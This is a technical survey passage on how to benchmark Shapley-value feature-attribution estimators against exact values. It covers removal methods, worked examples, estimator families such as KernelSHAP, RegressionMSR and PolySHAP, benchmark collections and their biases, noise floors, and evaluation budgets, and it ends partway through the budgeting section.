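# Measuring the accuracy of Shapley-value estimators on explanation games: mean-squared error, top-k precision and rank correlation

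## Explanation games, Shapley values and their estimators

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among the participants. Its best-known use in machine learning is feature attribution, which treats a model's input features (say, the income, age and debt in a loan application) as the participants and the model's prediction as the payoff. Each feature receives a number for how far it raised or lowered that prediction.

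Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Practitioners therefore use estimators, algorithms that approximate the values from a limited number of subsets. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 distinct algorithms, and more have appeared since. Researchers compare estimators on problems where they can also obtain the exact values, and measure how far the estimates are from them. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, did this on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and reported three measures. Mean-squared error is the average squared difference between estimated and exact values. Top-k precision is the share of the estimated top k features that belong to the true top k. Spearman correlation compares the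 estimated ranking of all features with the exact ranking.

### Turning a prediction into a game

A cooperative game is a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset, or coalition, of a set of players. To build a game from a trained model $f$, we treat its features as the players and pick a single input $x$, called the instance. For each coalition $S$, we keep the features in $S$ at their values in $x$ and choose a substitute for the rest, because $f$ needs a value for every feature. The result is the local explanation game of $x$, in which $v(S)$ represents the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Every instance has its own game, so two loan applicants assessed by the same model each have their own Shapley values.

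Three substitutes are common. In the table, $\bar S$ denotes the features outside $S$, $b$ a fixed reference input, and $X$ a random row from the data.

| Removal method | $v(S)$ | $v(\emptyset)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ | $f(b)$ |
| Marginal average | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ |
| Conditional average | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ |

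A fixed baseline requires one model call per coalition, but the attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender as a feature and an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

The marginal average replaces the missing features with values from many data rows and averages the predictions, which amounts to averaging the baseline game over many baselines. It ignores any link between the known and missing features, so the model may have to score combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with the weight of a small child.

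The conditional average avoids such combinations by drawing the missing features only from cases that match the known ones, but those cases are hard to find. As Chen and colleagues point out, hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. In practice one has to relax the match, assume a distribution, or train a second model to supply the averages, which makes the game values themselves approximations.

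All three methods appear in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP framework. The paper defines attributions with the conditional average, simplifies it to the marginal average by assuming independent features, and then to a baseline at the mean by also assuming a linear model. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conditional and marginal games are the same when features are independent, and that the marginal game equals the baseline game at the mean when the model is linear. Features are usually correlated and models non-linear, so the three games generally differ.

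### The Shapley formula and a worked example

Take a feature $i$ and a coalition $S$ that lacks it. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$ (a separate use of the word from the marginal average above). The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions without $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

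Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weights have a simple reading: put the features in a random order, add them one by one, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment $i$ joins. Within any one order the changes add up to the whole distance from the empty coalition to the full one, and the average keeps that sum. This is the efficiency property:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$$

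Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and linearity. Symmetry means that features that contribute equally get equal values. The dummy property means that a feature that never changes $v$ gets a value of zero. Linearity means that a feature's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game.

A game with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the model be

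$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 10 + 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_3 - 3x_1x_2x_3$$

and let the instance be $(1,1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0,0)$. Setting the absent features to zero gives all eight game values.

| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 19 |

For $d = 3$ the formula puts a weight of 1/3 on the contribution to the empty coalition, 1/6 on each contribution to a single feature, and 1/3 on the contribution to the other two together:

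- $\phi_1 = \tfrac13(14-10) + \tfrac16(16-12) + \tfrac16(20-10) + \tfrac13(19-12) = 6$
- $\phi_2 = \tfrac13(12-10) + \tfrac16(16-14) + \tfrac16(12-10) + \tfrac13(19-20) = 1$
- $\phi_3 = \tfrac13(10-10) + \tfrac16(20-14) + \tfrac16(12-12) + \tfrac13(19-16) = 2$

The values sum to 9, which is $19 - 10$, as efficiency requires. Feature 3 adds nothing alone, but its value is twice that of feature 2 because it adds 6 once feature 1 is present. Fumagalli and colleagues restate a result from game theory that gives the same values. Each feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Feature 1 gets 4 from its separate effect, half of the 6 from its interaction with feature 3, and a third of the −3 from the interaction of all three features, which again totals 6.

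### Why exact values need every coalition

Each feature's Shapley value depends on all eight coalition values in the example, both those with the feature and those without it, and every weight is nonzero. In a general game, the value of one coalition can't be inferred from the others, so an exact calculation needs all of them. A game with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, which is 256 for 8 features, 65,536 for 16 and 1,073,741,824 for 30. At one millisecond per evaluation, explaining one instance takes about a minute with 16 features and more than twelve days with 30. If each evaluation averages over 50 data rows, the number of model calls is 50 times larger.

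Brute-force computation commonly stops at 16 features. For *shapiq*, a software library for Shapley computations, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) evaluated every coalition in all their benchmark games with up to 16 players and stored the results for others to use. For some models, especially decision trees, special algorithms use the model's structure to compute exact values for many more features.

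An estimator has a budget $m$, the number of coalitions it may evaluate. Older studies often counted marginal contributions instead. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) argues for counting single evaluations of $v$, because running the model is the bottleneck and some estimators never compute a marginal contribution.

### How the estimators work

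**Permutation sampling** applies the random-order reading directly. It draws a few orders, adds the features one at a time in each, and averages each feature's changes. In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 yields changes of 4, 2 and 3 for features 1, 2 and 3, and the order 3, 2, 1 yields 7, 2 and 0. The averages are 5.5, 2 and 1.5, which sum to 9, as they must, but wrongly rank feature 2 above feature 3. The method uses evaluations inefficiently, because each one informs at most two features in a given order, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next.

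**Weighted linear regression** rests on a less obvious fact. Suppose one approximates the game by a linear function that starts at $v(\emptyset)$ and adds a fixed amount for each feature present, with the amounts constrained to sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. If the fit covers all coalitions between the empty and the full one, and weights a coalition of size $s$ by

$$w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

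then the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. This holds even where the linear function fits poorly. In the example it predicts $10 + 6 = 16$ for the coalition {1}, whose true value is 14, yet the coefficients come out at 6, 1 and 2. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, solves the same problem on a sample of coalitions, which it draws in proportion to the weights.

LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but changes the sampling. It draws a coalition size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$, then a random coalition of that size, so medium-sized coalitions turn up more often than in KernelSHAP. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) derived this scheme from statistical leverage scores, which measure how much each row matters to a regression. They proved accuracy guarantees for a budget that grows only slightly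 faster than the number of features. In their experiments, the error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library.

**Estimators that reuse every evaluation** treat the Shapley value of feature $i$ as the difference between two weighted averages of $v$, one over coalitions with $i$ and one over coalitions without it. Every coalition belongs to one of these two groups for each feature, so maximum sample reuse (MSR) can update all $d$ estimates with each sampled value. SVARM, by Kolpaczki and colleagues, keeps the two averages separately and alternates between two sampling distributions. One draw updates the "with" average of every feature in its coalition, and the next updates the "without" average of every feature outside its coalition. A refined version also groups coalitions by size, so that each draw updates all features.

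*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains a drawback of sample reuse in MSR. The variance of MSR grows with the squared size of the game values, whereas the variance of estimators built on marginal contributions grows with the squared differences between the values of neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller. Adding 1,000 to every output of a model changes no Shapley value, but it would make noise dominate a plain MSR estimate unless one first subtracted $v(\emptyset)$.

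**Proxy methods** fit a simpler model to the sampled game values and compute its Shapley values exactly. If the proxy fits imperfectly, a larger budget may never remove the resulting error. RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues introduced in the same paper, corrects this error using the linearity of Shapley values: the Shapley values of the game equal those of the proxy plus those of the residual, the part of the game that the proxy misses. The method usually takes boosted decision trees as the proxy and estimates the residual part with MSR, so the noise depends on the small residuals rather than the full game values. If the proxy is linear and the method uses the same samples for fitting and correcting, the correction is zero and the method becomes LeverageSHAP. Witter and colleagues report that their tree version does worse than KernelSHAP when samples are few but generally beats LeverageSHAP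 when they are plentiful. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) later confirmed that the residual correction improves estimates of Shapley values, though it can make estimates of interactions among several features worse.

**Polynomial methods** also use regression but add terms for pairs, triples or larger groups of features. PolySHAP fits such a polynomial and then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. Its estimates reach the exact values once the budget covers all coalitions, so it needs no residual correction. The number of terms is the obstacle, since 60 features already form 34,220 triples.

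OddSHAP, introduced in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026), reduces that number. In the Shapley formula, a coalition and its complement always have equal weights with opposite signs, so only the difference $v(S) - v(\bar S)$ matters, and any part of the game that takes the same value on both cancels out. This is also why paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, works well. OddSHAP fits boosted trees to find the strongest interactions among those that do not cancel, then runs the regression on these alone.

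### Accuracy, choice of game and usefulness

These methods differ greatly in accuracy. On a game with 14 words of a film review as features and a budget of 1,440 evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues measured an average mean-squared error of 0.00075 for MSR and 0.000031 for RegressionMSR, a factor of 24. Such a comparison shows which estimator comes closer to the exact Shapley values of a given game, but not whether the game was sensible to set up or whether the resulting explanation helps anyone.

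An estimator takes coalition values as input and works the same way whatever removal method produced them. Musco and Witter state that their analysis does not depend on the removal method. The method can still change what the Shapley values mean. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, construct a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In their data, nearly all rows have $x = 1$ and a $y$ of 1 or 2, with one rare case at $x = 5$, $y = 5$. Under the conditional average, fixing $x$ at 5 implies that $y$ is also 5, which raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. As a result, $x$ receives half the credit, 11.25, whereas it receives zero in a baseline or marginal game.

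Sundararajan and Najmi regard the 11.25 as a defect because it could lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. Chen and colleagues find both answers useful. The marginal game describes how the model computes its output, which suits debugging, and the conditional game can reveal that a model relies on a protected attribute through its correlates. Estimating the 11.25 more accurately would not settle this disagreement.

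Experiments with people have tested whether explanations are useful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No variant improved the analysts' performance over showing no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Poor estimation is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the attributions shown closely matched reference values from KernelSHAP runs with many samples. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyzed two earlier studies and considered explanations more broadly, found that all three types tested reliably improved people's decisions in detecting deception, but that explanations for sentiment classification added little to what people could do without them.

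Benchmarks against exact Shapley values measure only accuracy. They can be precise because they take the game as given and involve no human reader. Each instance therefore has one correct vector of $d$ numbers, and we can measure the distance of any estimate from it.

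## Choosing games and obtaining exact Shapley values

A benchmark can only include games whose exact Shapley values can be computed. These are games small enough to evaluate completely, games that explain models whose structure makes exact computation feasible, such as decision trees, and artificial games built from parts with known Shapley values. Each type of game has its own bias, so the choice of games affects which estimator performs best.

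### Evaluating every coalition

The most general method, which works for any model and any removal method, is to evaluate all $2^d$ coalitions, store the results and apply the Shapley formula. Estimators can then look up $v(S)$, so later experiments take little computation and everyone works with identical games. Muschalik and colleagues needed about 240 processor hours to compute the stored games of *shapiq* and about 1,920 hours to run the estimators in their benchmark.

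Exact computation usually stops at 16 features because of the amount of computation required. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) computed exact values for a neural network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. This took 262,144 evaluations for each of 100 test cases, or 26 million in all. Thies and colleagues went up to 25 features, or 33.6 million coalitions for a single instance.

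Images and texts usually have too many features for every coalition to be evaluated, so researchers group pixels and shorten texts. The image games in *shapiq* have 14 regions of similar pixels, or a grid of 9 or 16 square patches, as their players, and the film reviews are excerpts of at most 14 words. An ordinary budget covers much of such a small game. With 14 features, 1,600 evaluations cover about a tenth of all coalitions, and with 8 features, 256 evaluations cover all of them. People need estimators most for games with many more features, where testing them requires another source of exact values.

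### Exact algorithms for trees and graph networks

The TreeSHAP algorithms compute exact Shapley values for decision trees and for sums of trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. The easiest version to follow compares the instance $x$ with a fixed baseline $b$. At each split on the path from the root to a given leaf, $x$, $b$, both or neither may take the branch toward that leaf. If neither does at some split, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise, let $R$ be the features for which only $x$ takes the branch toward the leaf, and $L$ those for which only $b$ does. A coalition then reaches the leaf exactly when it contains all of $R$ and none of $L$.

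The tree's game is therefore a sum of simple games, one per leaf. In each, the coalitions that reach the leaf get its output $c$ and all others get 0. In a random order, a feature in $R$ adds $c$ if it joins after the rest of $R$ and before all of $L$. A feature in $L$ removes $c$ if it joins after all of $R$ and before the rest of $L$. With $r$ features in $R$ and $\ell$ in $L$, the Shapley values are

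$$\phi_i = c\,\frac{(r-1)!\,\ell!}{(r+\ell)!} \;\text{ for } i \in R, \qquad \phi_i = -c\,\frac{r!\,(\ell-1)!}{(r+\ell)!} \;\text{ for } i \in L.$$

A leaf with output 6 that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent adds 1 to the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 and subtracts 2 from that of feature 3. Summing these contributions over the leaves of all trees gives the exact Shapley values for one baseline, and averaging over many baselines gives those of the marginal game. The computation grows with the number of leaves and baselines rather than with $2^d$. Thies and colleagues used a general form of this method on models with up to 1,776 features.

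Another version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, uses no baselines. When a split concerns an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that took each. This defines a different game. Suppose a tree outputs 10 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and splits on $x_1$ first. In the training data, each feature is 1 in half of the rows, and the two agree in 80% of rows. For the instance (1, 1), the two removal methods give:

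| Removal method | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Marginal average | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

An estimator that samples the marginal game but is scored against path-dependent values would have a mean-squared error of 2.25 here, however large its budget. The estimator and the exact algorithm must use the same game. A simple way to check this is to enumerate a small example and compare the results.

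Shapley values can also be calculated exactly for some graph neural networks. Thies and colleagues used the GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm for networks that classify molecules, with the atoms as players. In a two-layer network, an atom's representation depends only on atoms at most two bonds away. If the network then combines these representations linearly, no interaction can involve atoms outside a shared neighbourhood. The algorithm therefore enumerates only the coalitions within neighbourhoods, which is feasible for sparse graphs such as molecules but not for densely connected ones.

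### Games built from known interactions

A researcher can also start from the interactions and build the game. The basic part is a unanimity game, which pays 1 if every member of a set $U$ is present and 0 otherwise. Since members share an interaction equally, each gets $1/|U|$ and everyone else gets nothing. Muschalik and colleagues draw random sets $U_1, \dots, U_n$ and random coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_n$ between −1 and 1, and add up the weighted games:

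$$v(T) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[U_j \subseteq T], \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{j:\, i \in U_j} \frac{a_j}{|U_j|}.$$

For example, suppose a game has 50 players and three terms: 0.5 for {12}, 0.6 for {3, 7} and −0.9 for {7, 12, 40}. Player 3 gets half of 0.6, or 0.3. Player 7 gets 0.3 from the pair and −0.3 from the triple, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it belongs to two interactions. Player 12 gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, player 40 gets −0.3, and the other 46 players get 0. The values sum to 0.2, the payoff of the full coalition. Evaluating all $2^{50}$ coalitions at one millisecond each would take more than 35,000 years.

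These games let an experimenter vary the number of players and the size of interactions separately, which no trained model allows. They are less realistic, because their interactions are random, whereas those in a trained model reflect its data. In sparse games, many players also have a Shapley value of exactly zero. With 50 players and 30 sets whose sizes are uniform between 1 and 5, about eight players on average belong to no set. These players are tied at zero, so their order in any ranking is arbitrary.

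### A long sampling run as the reference

For games outside these classes, some researchers run an estimator for a very long time and treat its result as exact. Ancona and colleagues did this for two of their three datasets. They ran Shapley sampling for about 800,000 iterations on each of 50 DNA sequences with 200 positions, and reported 6 million evaluations for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They considered the results faithful because Shapley sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many runs, but a single reference run still contains random error.

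The effect on the measured error is easy to derive. For one feature, let $\phi$ be the exact value, $\hat\phi$ the estimate under test and $\phi + \varepsilon$ the reference, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ and is independent of $\hat\phi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - \phi - \varepsilon)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat\phi-\phi\bigr]\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr] + s^2.$$

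The middle term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. Averaging over features gives the same result for the mean-squared error, with $s^2$ as the average variance. Even a perfect estimator would therefore have an average mean-squared error of $s^2$.

This floor adds the same amount to every estimator's expected error, which leaves the differences between estimators unchanged but brings their ratios closer to 1. If two estimators have true errors of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and $s^2$ is $10^{-5}$, the measured errors are about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so the first error appears only 27% larger than the second instead of four times as large.

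To estimate $s^2$, one can split the reference run into two independent halves. Each half has variance $2s^2$, so the expected squared difference between them is $4s^2$, and a quarter of the observed squared difference, averaged over features, estimates the floor. The floor should be well below the smallest error to be measured, and giving the reference run many times the tested budget does not guarantee this. On a real-estate game with 15 features, Fumagalli and colleagues measured a mean-squared error of $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for permutation sampling and $4.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for RegressionMSR at the same budget. If the error of permutation sampling falls in proportion to the budget, a reference run with 100 times as many samples would still have an error of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, about four times that of the RegressionMSR estimate being tested.

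A sampled reference also needs to be independent of the estimates it is used to test. Suppose the tested estimate averages the first $m$ of the $M$ draws that form the reference, and each draw has variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared difference is then $\sigma^2(1/m - 1/M)$, which is below the true expected squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. An estimate made from half of the reference draws would appear to have half its true error. Separate random seeds prevent this, but they don't help if the reference method has a bias that the tested method shares.

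In the related field of dataset valuation, a formula can serve as the reference. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) studied games in which the players are owners who pool their datasets. They proved that, under smoothness assumptions, an owner's Shapley value approaches a simple formula as the number of owners $I$ grows, and they compared estimators against that formula. The formula's error is of order $1/I$ and the Shapley value is of order $\log I / I$, so the relative error shrinks only as $1/\log I$. The result does not carry over to local explanation games, because the proof treats the other owners as independent draws from a common population, and a model's features are not.

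### Three collections of games

Most recent comparisons use or extend *shapiq*, a library of 100 benchmarks, each a combination of a task, a dataset and a model. In 84 of them, the games have at most 16 players and come with stored values for every coalition. A benchmark usually contains several games, such as 30 instances explained with the same model, for a total of 2,042 precomputed configurations. The other 16 benchmarks have 30 or 50 players and use tree algorithms or known interactions.

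Only 24 of the 100 benchmarks are labeled as local explanation, and they account for 720 of the stored games. Four more explain trees with 30 features. The rest concern other uses of Shapley values, such as valuing training data or selecting features, where estimators can rank quite differently. To measure how well an estimator explains predictions, it is best to filter the suite first.

The PolySHAP collection, by Fumagalli and colleagues, has 15 local explanation games with 8 to 101 features and 30 instances each. Ten are tabular and explain random forests of ten trees, and their exact values come from path-dependent TreeSHAP. The other five have 9 to 16 players and explain image and language models, and their exact values come from full enumeration.

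Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP collection is larger and more varied, with 54 datasets and games of 12 to 1,776 players. It covers 22 tabular datasets with TabPFN (a neural network pretrained for tables), 24 with boosted trees, six with image or language models and two with molecules. Thies and colleagues enumerated every coalition in games with up to 25 players and used exact algorithms for larger games. They added synthetic games with 70 and 90 players.

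| Collection | Local explanation games | Players | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *shapiq* | 24 enumerated benchmarks and 4 larger tree benchmarks | 8–30 | Enumeration, tree algorithm |
| PolySHAP | 15 games, 30 instances each | 8–101 | Enumeration, path-dependent TreeSHAP |
| ProxySHAP | 54 datasets | 12–1,776 | Enumeration, tree and graph algorithms |

Many games in all three collections explain tree models. In *shapiq*, 18 of the 20 enumerated tabular local-explanation benchmarks explain a decision tree, a random forest or boosted trees. In the PolySHAP collection, every game with more than 16 features explains a random forest. In the ProxySHAP collection, every tabular game with more than 25 features explains boosted trees. An estimator's good results on large games in these collections may therefore be due to the number of features or the type of model.

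### How the choice of games favours a method

Tree models are common in benchmarks because TreeSHAP computes their exact Shapley values quickly, but they may favour estimators that also use trees. If the game comes from a forest, RegressionMSR's boosted-tree proxy is similar in form to the model it approximates. Fumagalli and colleagues state that this gives RegressionMSR an inherent advantage on their tabular games. The table shows mean-squared errors from their experiments with paired sampling, averaged over instances. Budgets differ between games, so errors are comparable only within a row.

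| Game | $d$ | Model explained | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 | Random forest | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Adult | 14 | Random forest | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| Estate | 15 | Random forest | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| NHANES | 79 | Random forest | $3.1\times10^{-3}$ | $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ |
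| Crime | 101 | Random forest | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| IL60 | 60 | Random forest | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| CG60 | 60 | Random forest | $6.0\times10^{-5}$ | $4.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| ViT9 | 9 | Image model | $7.6\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| DistilBERT | 14 | Language model | $5.7\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $4.1\times10^{-5}$ |

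RegressionMSR's error is 116 times smaller than KernelSHAP's on Estate and 13 times smaller on Housing, but only two to three times smaller on the image and language models. This pattern is consistent with RegressionMSR having an advantage on tree models, but shared structure can't fully explain its success, because it also has lower error on the latter two.

Although CG60 explains a forest trained on simulated data with groups of correlated features, the error of RegressionMSR is nearly six times that of KernelSHAP and four times that of permutation sampling. The middle half of the instances lies between $2.0\times10^{-4}$ and $2.6\times10^{-4}$ for RegressionMSR and between $3.0\times10^{-5}$ and $4.2\times10^{-5}$ for KernelSHAP, so a few bad instances don't explain the gap. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute the result to the proxy, which approximates this game poorly. One likely reason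 is that many features have small, nearly additive effects. A linear regression needs one coefficient for each of them, while boosted trees need many splits to represent the same function.

The gap between RegressionMSR and KernelSHAP on CG60 also depends on paired sampling. Without it, KernelSHAP's error rises to $2.3\times10^{-4}$, almost the same as RegressionMSR's $2.4\times10^{-4}$, while permutation sampling reaches $1.0\times10^{-4}$. A tree proxy is thus not guaranteed to do well on a game built from a tree model, and an estimator's poor result on one game may partly reflect the settings of the estimators it is compared with.

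Thies and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may have the same bias, since it also uses a tree proxy. They report that it still outperforms the other methods on games from TabPFN, image and language models, graph networks and synthetic interactions. A cleaner test would hold the data fixed and change only the model. The California housing benchmarks in *shapiq* allow this because they cover a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network with the same eight features and removal methods.

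The choice of synthetic games can favour or penalise a particular estimator. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every pair of features, provided there are enough samples to fit that regression. It therefore returns the exact Shapley values from a modest number of samples when a game is built only from single features and pairs. It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such games but poorly on one full of ten-way interactions.

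### Noise inside the game

So far we have treated $v(S)$ as a fixed number. When $v(S)$ is a marginal average, it is often computed over a small sample of background rows, and the consequences depend on when we draw that sample.

Drawing the rows once and using them for every coalition makes the game deterministic, so it has exact Shapley values. Thies and colleagues do this with 50 rows for their larger tabular games. By linearity, the Shapley values are the average of those from 50 games, each with one row as its fixed baseline. If a feature's Shapley value varies between baselines with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 50 rows has a variance of $0.01/50 = 2\times10^{-4}$ around the value for the whole population, far above the errors of about $10^{-5}$ that good estimators reach on many games. The benchmark remains fair because every estimator is tested on the same 50 rows,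 but in this case the choice of rows affects the user's final numbers more than the choice of estimator does.

Drawing new rows at every call gives the same coalition a different value each time, so even full enumeration is no longer exact. The noise averages out less than one would expect from the number of evaluations, because the Shapley formula puts a weight of $1/d$ on each of four coalitions: the empty one, the full one, feature $i$ alone and everything except $i$. The full coalition has no missing features, so it has no noise. With 14 features and independent noise of variance $\omega^2$ on all other coalitions, the enumerated Shapley value has a variance of about $0.017\,\omega^2$, even after 16,384 evaluations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, this variance is $7\times10^{-6}$, which is enough to obscure the differences between the best estimators.

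It is therefore best to fix the background rows before the experiment and, for small games, to store the values. The same applies to conditional averages, because the sampling procedure or fitted model that supplies the missing features is part of the game. Games that replace missing words with a mask symbol or missing image regions with grey have no noise from sampling replacement values.

### When no exact values are available

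Some games have too many coalitions to enumerate, and there is no exact algorithm for the models they explain. Thies and colleagues faced this problem when explaining CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, using games with about 60 to 72 players. They estimated interactions based on the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, and evaluated the estimates with two proxies for accuracy.

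The first substitute tests how well an explanation predicts the game. One draws new coalitions, 1,000 in this case, predicts the value of each by adding up the attributions of its members, and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_T \bigl(\hat v(T) - v(T)\bigr)^2}{\sum_T v(T)^2}.$$

Here $v$ is measured relative to its value for the empty coalition. For ordinary Shapley values, $\hat v(T)$ is the sum of $\hat\phi_i$ over the features in $T$. A high $R^2$ means that the attributions summarise the game well, which is useful but different from accuracy. In the three-feature example of the previous section, the exact values 6, 1 and 2 give a squared error of 15 over all eight coalitions. The values 5.875, 0.875 and 1.875 are wrong for every feature but give a squared error of 14.625, so their $R^2$ is higher. The exact values can also fit very badly. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all 14 features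 are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1/14, so the sum for any seven features is 0.5, although the model outputs 0.

Insertion and deletion tests are the second substitute. Insertion adds features to the empty coalition in order of estimated importance, deletion removes them from the full coalition in the same order, and both track the model's output. With a good ranking, the output should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. Thies and colleagues report the area between the two curves for 200 image-text pairs.

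These tests depend only on the ranking and evaluate few coalitions. In the three-feature example, the exact ranking is 1, 3, 2. Deleting features in this order gives outputs of 19, 12, 12 and 10. The incorrect order 1, 2, 3 gives 19, 12, 10 and 10, which falls faster, so the deletion test scores it higher. The insertion test scores the exact ranking higher, because it gives 10, 14, 20 and 19, while the incorrect one gives 10, 14, 16 and 19.

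Both substitutes suit someone who wants an explanation that predicts or controls the model's output, regardless of how it relates to the Shapley formula. When the goal is to measure how far an estimate is from the Shapley values of a large game, a long, independent reference run with a measured error floor is the closer substitute.

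## Setting budgets, sampling options and repetitions

Once we have the games and their exact Shapley values, we can run each estimator at a range of budgets and plot its error against the budget. The curves depend on the estimators, but also on how we measure the budget, the smallest and largest budgets we test, and how each method samples coalitions.

### Evaluations or seconds

Most studies measure budgets in game evaluations, not seconds. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives three reasons. Running times depend on how well each method is programmed. Evaluating coalitions takes most of the time in explanation tasks, so differences in the remaining arithmetic hardly matter for complex models. And users of a remotely hosted model may pay for each call, however fast their estimator is.

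The estimator's own arithmetic affects running time when evaluations are fast. In PolySHAP's regression, the amount of computation grows with the budget times the square of the number of coefficients. With 30 features, KernelSHAP has 30 coefficients and third-order PolySHAP has 4,525, so its regression takes about 23,000 times as much computation for the same budget. Fumagalli and colleagues timed PolySHAP and RegressionMSR on two kinds of game. When each evaluation was a call to a vision transformer (a large neural network for images), all the methods took about the same time. When each evaluation was a single pass through a small random forest, the higher-order versions of PolySHAP were clearly slower, especially in games with many features.

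For OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues simulated evaluations that take between 0.001 and 1 second each. At 1 second, the curves of error against time were almost the same as those of error against the number of evaluations. At 0.001 seconds, the estimators' own computing time mattered more, but OddSHAP kept its lead. Its running time grows with the cube of the budget, because a larger budget also lets it fit more interactions.

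It is easy to report both measures. If an evaluation takes $c$ seconds and the estimator itself needs $t$ seconds, the total time is

$$T = c\,m + t.$$

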